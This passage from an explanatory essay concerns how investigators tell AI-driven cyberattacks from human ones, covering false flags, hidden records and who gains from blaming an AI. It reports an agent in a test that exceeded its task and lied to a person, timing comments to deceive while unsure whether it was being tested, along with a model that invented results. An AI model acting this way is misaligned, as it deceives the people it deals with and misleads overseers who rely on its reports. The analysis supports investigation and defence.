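The agent's intent is harder to establish than the limits of its task. According to SC Media, its reasoning suggests that it sometimes recognised it was in the real world and at other times believed it was still inside the test. Its plan to time the second comment shows that it meant to deceive whoever was reading, but not that it thought the reader was a real person.

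### People taken for AI, and AI taken for people

Demir told Reuters (2026) that he had taken the agent for a human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned that it was an AI only when AISI contacted him. Language models can lie too, so lying is weak evidence either way.

An agent that does good work is even easier to mistake for a person. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes a GitHub account called Kai Gritun, which appeared on 1 February 2026 and submitted 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers of several major projects accepted its work without realising an AI had written it. The account later sent unsolicited emails to other maintainers. If the emails offered a paid service, the seller would be the obvious person to ask what the agent had been told to do.

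Human activity can also be mistaken for AI activity. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by claiming that AI completed its customers' purchases. They alleged that contractors in the Philippines had done this by hand and that the rate of automation was effectively zero. On Moltbook, people may similarly have prompted some of the posts that others took as signs of machine consciousness.

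Mistaking people for AI is probably easier to correct than mistaking AI for people. Nate's contractors knew they were doing the work, and a company that employs people has wages to pay. When maintainers mistake an agent for a person, the operator may be the only one who knows otherwise, and may not be watching.

### Planted evidence

Some attackers plant false evidence of who they are. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The security company Kaspersky found a hidden record in one of the malware's files, listing the tools used to build it. The record exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But Olympic Destroyer relied on software newer than the tools in the record, so someone must have copied the record from the Lazarus malware. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military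 intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

The researchers exposed the forgery by checking one trace against another that the attacker hadn't thought to change. Investigators can check signs of an AI the same way, by comparing comments that read like an agent's reasoning with what the intruder did next.

Criminals have less need to forge signs of AI, because anyone can produce real ones by using an agent. A false flag is more likely to misrepresent who made the decisions. An operator who ordered a theft could later rewrite the instructions to request a harmless security check, so that the agent would seem to have exceeded its orders. If a provider hosted the model, its copy of the requests could reveal the edit. If the operator ran the model privately, investigators might have only the edited version.

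Attackers can also keep records from being created. The operator in Unit 42's case sent requests to American models through an intermediary and changed settings so that less information was stored or passed on. This didn't remove OpenAI's own records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had already refused some of the requests and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

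### Who gains from blaming or hiding an AI

Nearly everyone who claims that an AI acted alone can benefit from the claim. Security companies sell protection against such attacks, and Unit 42 follows its account of the DeepSeek campaign with a list of its parent company's products. An AI developer can gain too, because running an espionage campaign shows that its model is capable. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called Anthropic's announcement about GTG-1002 "a marketing stunt". But Anthropic also had to admit that attackers had fooled its model for some time and that the model had invented results, and companies don't normally include such admissions in advertising.

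Victims may also prefer to describe their attacker as sophisticated. In Taiwan, the agents used predictable passwords based on employee numbers and a user database that required no login. An official might find it easier to attribute the breach to a team of autonomous agents than to those weaknesses. Both explanations could be true, so investigators should ask whether a person with ordinary tools could have got in the same way.

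People can benefit from hiding an AI's involvement. An attacker who conceals the use of a hosted model can keep the account, and a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system may want to avoid lawsuits and regulators. AISI had little to gain from revealing that its own test had gone wrong, which makes its account more believable than a similar claim about a rival. But an organisation that admits an incident can still describe the cause in a way that favours itself, for example by saying that the agent exceeded its instructions when staff had instructed it poorly and failed to monitor it.

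An operator who ordered the crime has the strongest reason to blame the agent, so the operator's later conduct is useful evidence. Investigators would expect an operator whose agent stole a database by mistake to stop the agent, report the theft and leave the data alone. If the operator instead let the agent run for another week and sold the records, the operator probably wanted them, regardless of the agent's instructions. But the operator could also have decided to profit from a theft the agent committed unasked, so investigators would still need the original session log to establish whose idea it was.
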